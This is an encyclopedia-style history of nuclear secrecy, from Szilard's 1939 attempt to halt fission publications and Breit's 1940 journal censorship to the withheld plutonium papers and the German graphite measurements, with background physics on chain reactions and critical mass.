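# Nuclear secrecy: self-censored fission research, Restricted Data and the Progressive case

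## Fission, bomb materials and the kinds of knowledge a secret can protect

Nuclear secrecy is the practice of withholding information about nuclear weapons, their materials and the science behind them. It began in the 1930s, when a few physicists tried to control what they and their colleagues published. During the Second World War, the United States Army turned it into a system of guarded sites and divided tasks. Congress wrote it into law with the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which created a legal category, Restricted Data, for information on nuclear weapons, the special materials they need and the use of those materials for energy. Such information stays secret until officials release it. The category is still in force, and people deciding whether to publish risky work in other fields, including AI, often cite this history as a precedent.

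Much of the argument over nuclear secrecy turns on what there was to hide, and that takes some physics.

### Fission and the chain reaction

In December 1938 the Berlin chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann bombarded uranium (element 92) with neutrons, the uncharged particles in atomic nuclei, and found barium (element 56) among the products. Physics Today (2015) recounts that nobody had expected this. The uranium nucleus had split roughly in half, a process called fission. The pieces weigh slightly less than the nucleus and neutron they came from, and most of the missing mass becomes energy of motion as the fragments fly apart. None of this was ever secret. The first paper came out on 6 January 1939, and the survey *Nuclear Fission* (1939) describes a "deluge" of others before the end of February, from laboratories as far apart as Copenhagen and Berkeley.

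One fission releases a trivial amount of energy by everyday standards. But fission also releases neutrons, and each of those can split another nucleus. Whether the process keeps itself going is a matter of counting. Suppose each fission releases ν neutrons on average, and a fraction p of them go on to cause another fission while the rest escape or disappear into nuclei that don't split. Then each fission leads to

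k = ν × p

further fissions, and after n rounds one fission has become kⁿ. With k at 0.9, a million fissions dwindle to about 27 after a hundred rounds. With k at 1.1 they grow to about 14 billion. A power reactor holds k at 1, and a bomb needs it well above 1.

This is why a chain reaction depends on ν, the average number of neutrons each fission releases. If ν were 1, every neutron would have to cause another fission, which never happens, and no arrangement of uranium would work. If it is 2, the reaction survives the loss of up to half the neutrons, and if it is 2.5, up to 60%. In early 1939 nobody knew the number. The historian Spencer Weart reports in *Scientists with a secret*, his 1976 account of the physicists' first attempts at censorship, that the group at Columbia University estimated about two, which made a chain reaction look only barely possible. The true value is about 2.5.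 Four years later the people starting work on the bomb still did not know the exact average, according to Atomic Archive's *Los Alamos*.

In the simplified case where each fission causes exactly two more, the latest round contains 1,024 fissions after ten doublings and about a trillion after forty. A trillion is still fewer than the number of atoms in a billionth of a gram of uranium. A kilogram of uranium-235, the kind that matters here, contains about 2.56 × 10²⁴ nuclei, and 2⁸¹ is about 2.4 × 10²⁴, so 81 doublings roughly match the whole kilogram. The physicist Robert Serber did the same calculation in April 1943, in his introductory lectures at Los Alamos, the wartime bomb laboratory, and got 80. Intel Today's *The Los Alamos Primer* (2017), a blog commentary on the lecture notes, corrects both that figure and his count of the nuclei.

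Each round takes about ten billionths of a second, on the figures that Reed (2017), in *Revisiting The Los Alamos Primer*, gives, so the series is over in about a microsecond. Complete fission of the kilogram would release as much energy as some 20,000 tons of TNT. Nearly all of that arrives at the very end, since the last ten rounds account for 99.9% of the fissions. (In practice the material heats up and flies apart before most of it has split.)

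### Uranium, plutonium and critical mass

Natural uranium is a mixture of isotopes, forms of one element that differ in weight. More than 99% of it is uranium-238, and about 0.7% is uranium-235, which splits readily. Uranium-238 mostly slows neutrons down or absorbs them without splitting, so no amount of natural uranium will explode.

One solution is enrichment, or raising the share of uranium-235. The two isotopes behave almost identically in chemical reactions, so enrichment relies on tiny physical differences, chiefly a difference in mass of little more than 1%. It usually takes many repeated steps, each of which separates the isotopes only slightly. The methods discussed later in this history are gaseous diffusion, electromagnetic separation, centrifuges and lasers.

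The other way starts with a reactor. Slow neutrons are much more likely than fast ones to split uranium-235, so a chain reaction can run even in natural uranium if a material called a moderator slows the neutrons without absorbing too many. The two main candidates were graphite (a form of carbon) and heavy water (water made with a rare, heavier form of hydrogen). In the reactor, some of the uranium-238 absorbs neutrons and turns in a couple of steps into plutonium, a new element that also splits readily. Because plutonium is a different element, chemists can separate it from the uranium without having to sort isotopes. Weart calls this route the easiest one to an atomic bomb.

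A bomb needs enough of either material to sustain a chain reaction. Neutrons escape through the surface of a lump, and a small lump loses too many because it has a large surface for its volume. The critical mass is the smallest amount that keeps a chain reaction going under given conditions. In March 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists in Birmingham, estimated it at about a pound for uranium-235. By Reed's figures, that was too low by a factor of more than a hundred, because they had assumed that neutrons split the nuclei more easily than they do. Their memorandum nonetheless led the British government to commission a serious study of the bomb.

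Making these materials was most of the work. The American factories for uranium-235 and plutonium, at Oak Ridge in Tennessee and Hanford in Washington State, employed hundreds of thousands of people and cost close to $2 billion in 1945 dollars. According to Wilson (2021), in *The conundrums of atomic secrecy*, J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed Los Alamos, therefore wanted controls to concentrate more on nuclear materials than on the contents of documents. The postwar law did not follow this approach.

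### Four things a secret can protect

In *Loose Talk*, the historian of science Steven Shapin (2021) defines a secret as knowledge that some people have and that certain others are meant not to have. Classification is the official way of keeping a secret. Arvin Quist explains in *Security Classification of Information* that a government gives information a designation such as "Secret" and then restricts access to it, for instance to people who need it for their work. Declassification is the official release of that information.

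The physicist Louis Ridenour thought the word "secret" was misleading when officials applied it to science. He told a Senate committee in February 1946 that if he thinks of a number and keeps it to himself, nobody else can learn it, but if he keeps the critical mass of uranium-235 to himself, other people can still find it out without his help. Quist's chapter *Subjective and Objective Secrets* builds on this contrast. The date of an invasion can be stated in a few words, and anyone can understand it. The general who chose it can change it, and it loses its value once the troops land. The number of neutrons per fission is the same for everybody and never changes, and any competent laboratory with the right materials and equipment can measure it. On this view, keeping a fact about nature secret can only delay its discovery by others.

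Ridenour wanted the United States to rely on what he called "security by achievement", leaving the science open and staying ahead by working faster. The weak point in his case is its assumption that rivals will get the right answer reasonably soon. Laboratories sometimes measure things badly, as German physicists did with carbon in 1940, and it can then take them a long time to get the right answer.

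Building a bomb takes several kinds of knowledge, which leak in different ways. At least four are worth protecting: the fact that the device is possible, which route to it works, its design, and the skill to build it.

The simplest of these secrets is that a bomb is possible, and any visible test or use in war reveals it. The whole world learned it when the United States bombed Hiroshima on 6 August 1945. According to the University of Chicago Magazine, some people in the American discussions before then argued that if the bomb were never dropped, even experimentally, other countries might assume the project had failed and never try to build one. The argument has some force, because anyone who starts today is spared the first builders' doubt about whether a bomb could work. But the physics published in 1939 had already made the possibility plain to specialists in several countries.

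A rival who knows the working route can save money, because he knows which expensive plants not to build. This knowledge includes negative results. Learning that a method fails, or that a material absorbs too many neutrons, is as useful as learning that another one succeeds. A single published measurement, an official history or a conspicuous factory can reveal the route. Foreign scientists can also find it by doing the measurements themselves, though they may settle on a different route. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project (the American wartime bomb programme), conceded that other routes existed when he told a House committee in October 1945 about the "hundreds and hundreds of problems" his scientists had solved. "There are other ways to do this," he said. "We hit one way."

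Designs consist of drawings, dimensions and specifications, which a spy with access to them can leak. They are hard to keep secret because so many people need them. Ridenour pointed out that a handful of staff planners can keep an invasion date secret, whereas hundreds or thousands of designers, manufacturers and users have to know about a weapon. Outsiders can also reconstruct a design from scattered information. In 1979 Howard Morland, a journalist with little training in physics, used interviews and encyclopedia articles to draw a hydrogen bomb accurately enough that the government went to court to stop him from publishing it. But unlike a constant of nature, a design has no single right answer, so a country that starts from the same physics may build a different weapon.

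Unlike the other kinds of knowledge, skill cannot be photographed. MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, describe tacit knowledge as knowledge embodied in people rather than in words, equations or diagrams. The idea comes from the chemist Michael Polanyi, who wrote that "we can know more than we can tell". Michael Aaron Dennis, in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, a 2013 article in a CIA journal, illustrates it with the cyclotron, an early particle accelerator. Its inventor, Ernest Lawrence, and his group at Berkeley published many papers on it, but other laboratories often failed to build one until they hired somebody who had worked at Berkeley. Even Merle Tuve, an outstanding experimenter, brought in a Berkeley graduate to make sure he could get a cyclotron built in Washington.

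Skill therefore spreads when people move. Newcomers without access to skilled people have to reinvent it by trial and error. Dennis judges that lacking the skill probably won't stop a weapons programme but will make it slower, more expensive and more prone to early failure. Skill can also become easier to acquire. Dennis gives the example of PCR, the standard technique for copying DNA, which in its early days depended on one technician in each laboratory with "golden hands" and is now done by a machine the laboratory buys. Skill can also be lost, and MacKenzie and Spinardi argue that if weapons design stopped and no new generation learned it, nuclear weapons would in a qualified sense be uninvented. Groves considered the ingenuity of American workers and managers the biggest class of secret he had, which, if he was right, means that classification protected the smaller part of the American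 lead.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. The term is broader than classification because the information need not be secret or involve a government. Bostrom distinguishes a data hazard, such as a blueprint, from an idea hazard, where a general idea, such as using fission to make a bomb, is enough for a suitably prepared developer to fill in the rest. He also describes an attention hazard, where someone raises the risk merely by pointing out something already in print. Suppression can create this hazard too, because an adversary who notices that someone is hiding an idea may infer that it is valuable.

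### Weart's list of discoveries

If there had been one secret of the atomic bomb, a list of the relevant discoveries ought to show it. Weart drew up a partial list, grouped by whether the discoverers published their findings at the time.

| Date | Finding | Who | Published then? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1934 | Bombardment with particles can make ordinary elements radioactive | Joliot and Curie (France); Fermi (Italy) | Yes |
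| December 1938 | Neutrons can split uranium | Hahn and Strassmann (Germany); Frisch (Denmark) and Meitner (Sweden) | Yes |
| March 1939 | Fission releases neutrons | Two groups in the US, one in France | Yes |
| March 1939 | Each fission releases two or three of them | The same groups | Yes |
| March 1939 | Uranium-235 is the isotope that splits | Bohr and Wheeler (US) | Yes |
| June 1939 to February 1940 | A reactor will work, given a suitable moderator | Szilard (US); groups in France, Germany and the USSR | No |
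| Spring 1940 | Carbon is a suitable moderator | Anderson and Fermi (US) | No |
| Spring 1940 | Reactors can make plutonium | Turner (US) | No |
| Spring 1940 | Enough uranium-235 for a critical mass can be isolated | Frisch and Peierls (UK) | No |

Any good physicist could tell from the published results in the table that a chain reaction might be possible, while the unpublished results concern which route to take. The table includes nothing on bomb design or the skill of building one, because in the spring of 1940 nobody had a working design or any experience of building a bomb.

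Who made each finding matters as much as the finding itself. Physicists in four countries worked out, without publishing, that a reactor was feasible, so none of them could have kept the others from it by staying silent. Weart lists only one group for the carbon finding, so silence there might have made a difference. The finding in the last row depended on asking a new question. In early 1939, ideas for a bomb involved tons of natural uranium, and according to Weart nobody had seriously considered isolating a substantial quantity of the rare isotope. Frisch and Peierls got a long way by asking what would happen if someone did. Quist notes that others can discover a fact of nature if they ask the right question, so sometimes the question itself is worth keeping secret.

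Belief in a single secret persisted despite the evidence against it. The historian Alex Wellerstein (2008) writes that from 1945 on, scientists fought the idea that one "atomic secret" made the difference between having a bomb and not having it. In a 1946 book reviewed in *Time*'s *World War III Preview*, the physicists Frederick Seitz and Hans Bethe argued that almost any industrial nation could start producing bombs in about five years without stealing anything, since there was no essential secret to steal. This is compatible with what Groves told Congress. If building a bomb requires solving hundreds of problems, no single solution is the secret, but a government that withholds enough of them may still delay a rival by years.

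## Szilard's attempt to stop publication on fission, 1933 to April 1939

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who left Germany for England in 1933, began to worry about nuclear secrecy five years before fission was discovered. According to the US Department of Energy's *Leo Szilard*, he was crossing a London street that September when he realized that a chain reaction, and therefore an atomic bomb, might be possible. A chain reaction would require an element that released more than one neutron for each one it absorbed, and he didn't know of any. He wrongly suspected beryllium and spent the next few years investigating other elements.

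### The secret patent and the 1935 proposal

In 1934 Szilard applied for a British patent on the idea, which he wanted the government to keep secret. By 1936 officials had agreed, according to AI Impacts, a research project that collects historical precedents for handling risks from AI.

Szilard's aim in seeking the patent is uncertain. Weart describes patenting as the only means then open to a scientist who wanted to restrict how others used his work. Wellerstein, in Katja Grace's *Interview with Alex Wellerstein* (2014), thinks Szilard mainly wanted attention. A secret military patent had to go before security officials and technical experts, who might then pay for experiments, though they never did. The patent could not have kept the idea secret, because other people had it too. Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, notes that the Soviet physicist Lev Landau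 thought of a neutron chain reaction independently in 1934. Frédéric Joliot in Paris, who had just won a Nobel Prize with his wife Irène Curie, speculated in his 1935 prize lecture about explosive transmutations that might spread through matter. Physics Today's *France's Oppenheimer* (2025) reprints the passage.

Szilard also wanted an agreement among scientists. In 1935 he wrote to F. A. Lindemann, the head of physics at Oxford, proposing that physicists share results in the dangerous area only with nuclear physicists in England, America and perhaps one or two other countries. Leading British physicists were unreceptive. They thought his chain reaction unworkable, and they were right about the mechanisms he then had in mind. They also suspected that he had taken out patents to make money, and they found secrecy foreign to science. Szilard had expected resistance, telling Lindemann that action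 would look premature to many people until it was too late.

On 21 December 1938, Szilard wrote to the British Admiralty to withdraw the patent because he couldn't make the process work, according to the notes to his reminiscences in *The Intellectual Migration*. Hahn and Strassmann found fission that month, and Szilard cancelled the withdrawal by telegram on 26 January 1939.

### Fermi's objection and the letter to Joliot

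Szilard was by then in New York without a job. In a 1960 typescript, *America 1938 through November 1940*, he recalled that after the news of fission he urgently needed to find out whether a splitting uranium nucleus releases neutrons, and to contact the laboratories in America, England and France that might think of the same experiment. If it did, he thought the three countries should keep the result from Germany.

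Szilard started with Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia, who had just arrived from Fascist Italy. He asked Fermi's colleague I. I. Rabi to pass on his worry, and Rabi reported that Fermi's answer was "Nuts!" When Szilard and Rabi went to ask what he meant, Fermi said that a chain reaction was a remote possibility, perhaps 10 per cent. Rabi replied that 10 per cent was not remote if it meant they might die of it. Szilard later said that he and Fermi both wanted to be conservative, but Fermi took this to mean playing the possibility down, while he took it to mean assuming the worst and taking precautions.

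Szilard turned to Joliot because of a telegram that a Columbia secretary had opened by mistake. In it, Hans Halban, one of Joliot's collaborators, told a colleague that Joliot's experiments were secret. Szilard assumed this meant fission, but Joliot had not begun his fission work when the colleague left Paris, and Weart cannot say what the cable referred to. Szilard read it as the ordinary secrecy of a scientist who doesn't want rivals to reach the next result first, not the kind he wanted.

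Szilard's letter to Joliot of 2 February 1939 was tentative. He said he was writing only because he might have to send a cable some weeks later, and the letter would help Joliot understand it. He raised the possibility of neutrons, a chain reaction and bombs, and suggested that physicists might need to stop publishing on the subject. Two days later Fermi wrote to Joliot that he was working on uranium fission, as he supposed every nuclear physics laboratory was. He asked for help for another refugee but did not mention secrecy. Joliot's team had good reason to think that Fermi would publish. When Szilard's cable didn't come, they concluded that he had dropped the idea and "simply published", as Lew Kowarski, the team's third member, put it.

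### Two papers on hold

The neutrons from fission were hard to detect because an experimenter has to fire neutrons at uranium to split it and then pick out the few new ones. Szilard used a source that gave off only slow neutrons, a block of beryllium with radium inside it, so any fast neutrons had to come from fission. He borrowed $2,000 from an inventor, rented a gram of radium and joined Walter Zinn, who had already built a suitable detector. On 3 March they saw the fast neutrons in one afternoon. Fermi had been struggling with a source of fast neutrons in his experiment, so he borrowed Szilard's source and saw the new neutrons as well.

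Both groups sent papers to the *Physical Review* on 16 March, the day after German troops marched into what remained of Czechoslovakia. A few days later Szilard, Fermi and Edward Teller, another Hungarian refugee, met in Washington to decide whether to publish them. Szilard and Teller opposed publication. Fermi thought it basic to scientific morality, but he said that this was a democracy and accepted the majority's decision. He arranged for the journal to hold the papers indefinitely.

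Then they learned that the French had published in *Nature* that fission releases neutrons. Fermi thought there was no longer a secret to keep. Szilard answered that the French had not yet published the number of neutrons per fission, on which a chain reaction depended. They took the question of whether to publish to George Pegram, the head of Columbia's physics department, who was slow to decide.

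### The proposal of 31 March

While Pegram deliberated, Szilard and Victor Weisskopf, an Austrian émigré and close friend of Halban's, drafted a telegram to Paris proposing a more careful version of the 1935 plan. Physicists would continue sending papers to journals, so that the submission date would establish who had discovered what, but the journals would delay printing until it was certain that no harm would follow. In the meantime, manuscripts would circulate privately among cooperating laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark.

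The group gathered support in about a week, without government involvement or a budget. The British physicists Patrick Blackett and John Cockcroft promised to help and expected *Nature* and the Royal Society to cooperate. Niels Bohr, who was visiting from Copenhagen, doubted that the plan would work but drafted a letter asking his institute to wait. Merle Tuve's group at the Carnegie Institution in Washington agreed to hold back future papers. John Tate, the editor of the *Physical Review*, joined too. He saw nearly all important American physics papers, so he could put anyone new to the subject in touch with the others.

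The French replied around 5 April. They called the proposal "very reasonable" but too late, because they had learned that on 24 February an American news agency, Science Service, had reported the work of Richard Roberts, a member of Tuve's group.

This was a misunderstanding. The neutrons Roberts had seen came out over several seconds, from the radioactive fragments that fission leaves behind. There are too few of these delayed neutrons to sustain a chain reaction. The important ones are released at the moment of splitting. A later Science Service release, of 16 March, had wrongly described the French discovery as a confirmation of Roberts's, and Weart thinks it very likely that the French had read it. To the French, the Americans seemed to be asking for silence about a result they had already given to the newspapers and taken credit for. Szilard cabled back the next day that Roberts's neutrons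 were harmless and that his group had promised to cooperate. Joliot replied, "My opinion is to publish now."

Pegram then decided that Columbia should publish too. By Szilard's account, this decision also rested on a mistake. Rabi had visited the University of Illinois, found that the physicist Maurice Goldhaber knew about the Columbia results, and concluded that the news was out. But Szilard had told Goldhaber under a promise of secrecy, and Goldhaber had spoken to Rabi only because Rabi belonged to the Columbia circle. Pegram also didn't know how many laboratories had by then agreed to wait. Nobody had a list of who was in the agreement, so a physicist who met an informed colleague couldn't tell whether that colleague was part of it or had learned the news through a leak.

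### What each laboratory stood to lose

The misunderstandings mattered because each laboratory's decision depended on what it expected the others to do. As a rough model, waiting makes sense for a laboratory if

p × q × S > L

Here p is the chance that every other laboratory also waits, and q is the chance that Germany neither obtains the result nor finds it independently if they all wait. S is the value the laboratory places on keeping the result from Germany, and L is what it gives up by not publishing.

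Weart reconstructs the French team's reasons for refusing from their recollections, and these reasons bear on all four quantities. The team could hardly believe that everyone would keep to an unprecedented pact, which as far as they knew came from two refugees on the fringe of Columbia, so p was low. (Weart suggests that a letter from Fermi, Bohr or a leading American might have persuaded them.) They doubted that papers passing around four countries would stay out of Germany and the Soviet Union, and thought scientists there surely understood the importance of chain reactions anyway, so q was low. They thought a bomb was many years away, if it was possible at all, so S was modest. Joliot wanted to build power reactors, and publishing first would help him raise the money, so L was high. He also disliked secrecy on principle.

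Szilard's arrangement made it easier for physicists to accept not publishing. The submission date protected a discoverer's claim to priority, and physicists who withheld their results could still learn from one another through private manuscripts. But each extra copy made a leak more likely.

The larger difficulty was that a single publication would reveal a result to everybody. If seven laboratories each had a 90% chance of staying quiet, and decided independently, all seven would do so only 48% of the time. In practice, their decisions depended on one another. Eugene Wigner, a Hungarian friend of Szilard's at Princeton, wrote to the British physicist Paul Dirac that the Americans were willing to wait but knew they might lose out if others published first. They would accept silence if everyone else did, but would have little reason to continue once somebody refused.

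Szilard argued that if Columbia kept its results secret even after the French published, it would know Joliot's results while Joliot wouldn't know Columbia's, and in the end Joliot "would have to come around". The threat was weak because carrying it out would have hurt Columbia. Its physicists would have had to watch the French take the credit for one discovery after another, while the information still reached Germany through *Nature*. Fermi wouldn't do it, and Joliot had no reason to expect that he would.

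### The paper of 22 April

The French sent their measurement of the number of neutrons released per fission to *Nature* on 7 April, and it appeared on 22 April. Their figure of between three and four was well above both Columbia's estimate and the true value of about 2.5. The error made a chain reaction look easier than it is, since at 3.5 neutrons per fission a reaction could lose up to 71% of them and keep going.

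Governments heard about the French work almost at once. In Britain the physicist George Thomson decided to warn his government and to start experimenting with uranium. In Germany Georg Joos wrote to the Reich Ministry of Education, and Paul Harteck and Wilhelm Groth wrote separately to the War Office. A secret German meeting on fission followed on 29 April, and by Ord's account a secret project began in the War Office immediately afterwards. The French work may also have prompted Igor Kurchatov and others to write to the Soviet Academy of Sciences about uranium, although Weart is less sure of this.

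### How close the plan came

Weart judges that the scheme came "within an inch of success", which is a fair description of the negotiations. By the first days of April the plan needed little more than the consent of one team in Paris, and that team was responding to an error in a press release. The physics gives Weart some support too. He points out that only a few places could have done the neutron experiment, and only the Paris and Columbia groups were doing it. The timing of the official reactions also suggests that Szilard was right about which result to protect. The letters to the German authorities followed the April paper, which gave the number of neutrons, and not the March note, which reported that they existed.

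Bohr and Fermi objected instead that the matter was already public. The possibility of a chain reaction certainly was. Ord reports that Fermi, Joliot and J. Robert Oppenheimer each thought of it within about a week of one another after hearing about fission, and the Science Service release of 24 February had put it in a headline. Even Weisskopf remembered the campaign as "a hopeless thing" that they felt they had to try. No agreement in April could have hidden the possibility from German physicists, who were free to make the measurements themselves.

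The plan could at best have gained time, but it might not have needed much. When war broke out in September, scientists in Germany, France and Britain stopped publishing on fission. If Joliot's number had stayed out of print for the little over four months until then, it might not have appeared at all during the war. It is impossible to know whether a German group would have measured it by then. A first German measurement could also have come out low, as Columbia's did, and caused less alarm. British physicists would have had access to the manuscripts, so the delay would mainly have affected Germany and the Soviet Union. The plan therefore looks better than Bohr and Fermi thought it was, though its benefit depends on the manuscripts not leaking.

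Katja Grace studied Szilard's efforts in 2015 for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the risks of advanced AI. According to MIRI's *New report*, a summary of her findings that MIRI says was not separately vetted, she concludes that the patent neither kept the technology secret nor interested the military. His other secrecy efforts were more successful, in her view, and kept many sensitive results out of print. She thinks they probably slowed the German project, averaged over the ways events might have gone, but may have made little difference in the end because that project fell far behind the American one for unrelated reasons. She also holds that Joliot's publication caused several powers to begin nuclear weapons programmes. Weart's weaker claim, about officially supported research into nuclear energy, fits the events of April 1939 better.

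In his interview with Grace, Wellerstein puts more weight on how the campaign affected the physicists. It got them thinking about weapons and about reviewing papers for security before publication, and in 1940 American physicists set up their own censorship, which held.

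## The physicists' own censorship of fission papers, 1939 to 1942

Britain, France and Germany went silent on fission when war began in September 1939, and Weart reports that the silence also covered anything else remotely of military interest. American physicists noticed the German restriction before the end of the year, according to *Nuclear Fission*. Physicists in the neutral United States and Soviet Union went on publishing much as before.

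European physicists still published some fission research. Early in 1940 Szilard received a reprint from the October 1939 issue of a French journal, in which Joliot's group described an experiment with uranium and water. Szilard and Fermi had done a similar experiment, but only the French arrangement let Szilard conclude that uranium and water came very close to sustaining a chain reaction. He thought that replacing the water with graphite should be enough to sustain one. In *The Intellectual Migration*, Szilard recalls that he asked Fermi what he thought of the paper, and Fermi answered, "Not much."

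It was also hard to judge what was safe to print. In June 1939 Rudolf Peierls hesitated over a paper on critical mass because he didn't want to draw attention to such a delicate subject. He published it once he was convinced that a bomb would require separating a substantial amount of uranium-235, which seemed improbable. Nine months later he and Frisch calculated that the separation could be done.

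Szilard hoped that the American government would take charge of secrecy. In October 1939 President Roosevelt set up an Advisory Committee on Uranium under Lyman Briggs, the director of the National Bureau of Standards, in response to a letter that Szilard drafted and Albert Einstein signed. Szilard told Briggs that a young physicist who gave up publishing made a sacrifice and ought to receive something for it, perhaps extra salary from a special fund. The committee did almost nothing. At a meeting on 27 April 1940 an observer, Admiral Harold Bowen, suggested that the scientists themselves impose whatever censorship they thought necessary.

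### Papers held back one at a time

By then Szilard had withheld a paper of his own. In February 1940 he finished detailed calculations for a uranium-graphite reactor and concluded that it would probably work. He sent the *Physical Review* a short version and then the full paper, each time asking the editor, John Tate, to delay printing.

Szilard also used the paper to put pressure on the government. By his account, he and Einstein agreed to take the position that he would publish unless officials asked him not to and took some action on uranium. Einstein wrote on 7 March that the work would appear in print unless somebody held it up. An intermediary forwarded the letter to Roosevelt, and the April meeting followed. This was an odd way to promote secrecy, because if officials had ignored him, Szilard would have had to publish the calculations or back down.

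In late April he persuaded Herbert Anderson, a graduate student who worked with Fermi, to hold back his doctoral thesis, already in proof, on how uranium absorbs neutrons.

Anderson and Fermi had meanwhile measured how readily carbon absorbs neutrons, using graphite that Columbia bought with the government's first $6,000, and found that it absorbed very few. When Szilard suggested not publishing the value, Fermi thought the idea absurd and lost his temper. But Pegram, who had decided in favor of publishing a year earlier, now wanted the value withheld. Fermi complied, and told Szilard of Pegram's wishes on Szilard's next visit.

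On 27 May, Louis Turner of Princeton sent Szilard a paper called "Atomic Energy from U238". Turner had worked out how a reactor would turn uranium-238 into plutonium, a process neither Szilard nor Fermi had thought of. Szilard replied that his own paper was secret, which implied an official effort to withhold such work. No such effort existed yet, but Turner asked the *Physical Review* to delay publishing his paper.

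These decisions depended on Szilard hearing about a result before it went to press, and within three weeks one got past him.

### The neptunium letter and Breit's committee

On 15 June 1940 the *Physical Review* printed a letter by Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson of Berkeley, who had bombarded uranium with neutrons and found element 93, neptunium. This is the first step in Turner's sequence, because neptunium decays into plutonium. According to Weart, McMillan and Abelson hadn't connected their work with fission, so an appeal to authors' consciences would not have stopped them. Physicists as far away as Britain protested the letter's publication.

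Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, had already proposed controlling what journals published on fission. He had discussed secrecy at length with Szilard and Wigner, and he made the proposal in a committee of the National Academy of Sciences' National Research Council, where he sat as a new member of the Academy. Henry Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes* (1945), the official American account of the bomb project, dates the proposal to April 1940, while Weart dates it to around the beginning of June. Both dates are before the neptunium letter, but the protests helped to settle the argument in favour of Breit's proposal.

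The Council set up a Reference Committee covering all research of possible military interest, chaired by the Princeton mathematician Luther Eisenhart. Breit chaired its subcommittee on uranium, whose other members were Jesse Beams, Briggs, Pegram, Harold Urey and Wigner. Breit recalled in a telephone interview that he described the subcommittee's subject as isotopes to avoid mentioning uranium (Weart 1975, *Gregory Breit*).

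An editor who doubted whether a paper should appear sent a copy to Breit, directly or through Eisenhart. Breit usually mailed it to the subcommittee for comment and then told the editor the decision. The subcommittee approved harmless papers. Under Breit's plan, sensitive ones would go only to a limited number of people working on the subject. He told the editors that he expected to publish these papers eventually, perhaps as a book, with the original date of each and an acknowledgement of the authors' public spirit.

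The physicists' censorship had no legal force. Breit trusted his reviewers, but they had no official clearance. He left Szilard out because of some prejudice against Szilard, and he had trouble over Hans Bethe because somebody in a high position suspected Bethe of being unreliable.

Weart writes that the censorship of American fission research was total within a few weeks. According to the National Academies' *The Academy in World War II*, 237 journals were cooperating with the wider committee within a year. After that, the number of papers referred to the committee fell almost to nothing because, Smyth explains, most physicists went into war work. A wartime item in TIME reports that the *Physical Review* had gone from two issues a month to one because there was so little new research that wasn't secret. The committee therefore mattered mainly in its first year or so, when physicists outside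 the secret projects were still writing papers on fission.

### Why the plan held in 1940

Breit's plan was much like the one that collapsed in April 1939, including the dated submissions and private manuscripts. But the earlier plan had needed the consent of laboratories in several countries, and Joliot's refusal ended it. By June 1940, British physicists had already stopped publishing on fission, and German troops were pursuing what was left of the French army. Breit had to persuade people in only one country, and Americans who withheld their results no longer had to worry that physicists in Paris would soon publish the same findings.

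The editors' agreement also meant that authors no longer decided alone whether to publish. An author who objected to secrecy, or who had failed to see the danger, could no longer release a result just by sending it to a journal.

Opinion had also changed. Ernest Lawrence wrote to Breit that he would have opposed any such procedure six months earlier, but that the country was now in many respects "essentially on a war basis". It probably helped that the request came from a member of the National Academy rather than a refugee without a post, since the French had doubted the 1939 proposal partly because of who sent it. The promise of credit meant that authors lost less by withholding papers, but Szilard's 1939 plan had also protected priority, so this can't explain much of the difference. The war explains most of it, because it removed the foreign competitors and persuaded people like Lawrence,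 whom Szilard's arguments alone might never have persuaded.

### The withheld papers in print

In March 1946, Tate listed 18 letters and articles on nuclear physics that their authors had voluntarily withheld during the war. Robert Garisto, the chief editor of *Physical Review Letters*, found the list in a folder of old correspondence, as he recounts in *How the Discovery Papers on Plutonium Were Finally Published* (APS News, 2024). The list covers only what one journal was about to print, so the full number of withheld papers may be higher. Two of the 18 reported the discovery of plutonium by Glenn Seaborg, McMillan and their colleagues, who had submitted them in January and March 1941. Many of the listed papers, including those two, appeared in the April 1946 issue.

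Their release was nearly as informal as the censorship. Tate sent the papers to the printer on 5 March and wrote the same day to Edward Condon, the president of the American Physical Society, to give him a chance to object. Condon replied three weeks later. He agreed that further delay would only hold up research, but he was nervous about "spy scare hysteria" and suggested asking Richard Tolman, who had just stepped down as head of the Manhattan Project's declassification committee. Tolman thought that authors and editors had no legal obligation to consult anybody, but that a prudent editor would do so anyway because the Espionage Act might apply. Tate had already warned Tolman that it was probably too late to stop publication.

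The authors all wanted their papers published but had waited about five years. The delay did no lasting harm to the reputations of Seaborg and McMillan, who shared the 1951 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for this work.

### Carbon and the German reactor

Weart makes the largest claim for the physicists' censorship when he argues that publishing the carbon measurement might conceivably have changed the course of the war. German physicists wrongly concluded from their own experiments that carbon absorbed too many neutrons, so they relied on heavy water and never got enough of it.

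The experiment in question took place in Heidelberg in January 1941. Walther Bothe and Peter Jensen built a sphere of tightly packed graphite bricks from the Siemens company, the purest carbon that German industry made in quantity, and measured how far neutrons travelled through it. From this distance, the diffusion length L, they calculated how strongly the graphite absorbed neutrons:

σₐ = 1 / (3 × N² × σₛ × L²)

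Here N is the number of atoms per unit volume, and σₐ and σₛ are a nucleus's cross-sections, or effective target areas, for absorbing and deflecting a neutron. An L of about 36 cm gave an absorption cross-section of 9.2 millibarns (a millibarn is 10⁻²⁷ square centimetres). Bothe burned some graphite and measured the ash to find how much of this was due to impurities. They accounted for 1.7 millibarns, leaving 7.5 for carbon itself, with an uncertainty of 1. Another German physicist, Karl-Heinz Höcker, had calculated that a reactor could work with 7.8 at most. Bothe concluded that carbon was hardly usable.

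Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024), in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*, reworked the calculation with modern data.

| Absorption by | Millibarns |
| --- | --- |
| Pure carbon, Heisenberg's prediction, 1939 | 3.0 |
| Pure carbon, Anderson and Fermi, April 1940 (withheld) | 3.0 |
| Pure carbon, Bothe and Jensen, January 1941 | 7.5 |
| Pure carbon, modern value | 3.2 |
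| Siemens graphite, Bothe and Jensen | 9.2 |
| Siemens graphite, corrected by Park and colleagues | 7.7 |
| Graphite made for the first American reactor, corrected | 4.1 |

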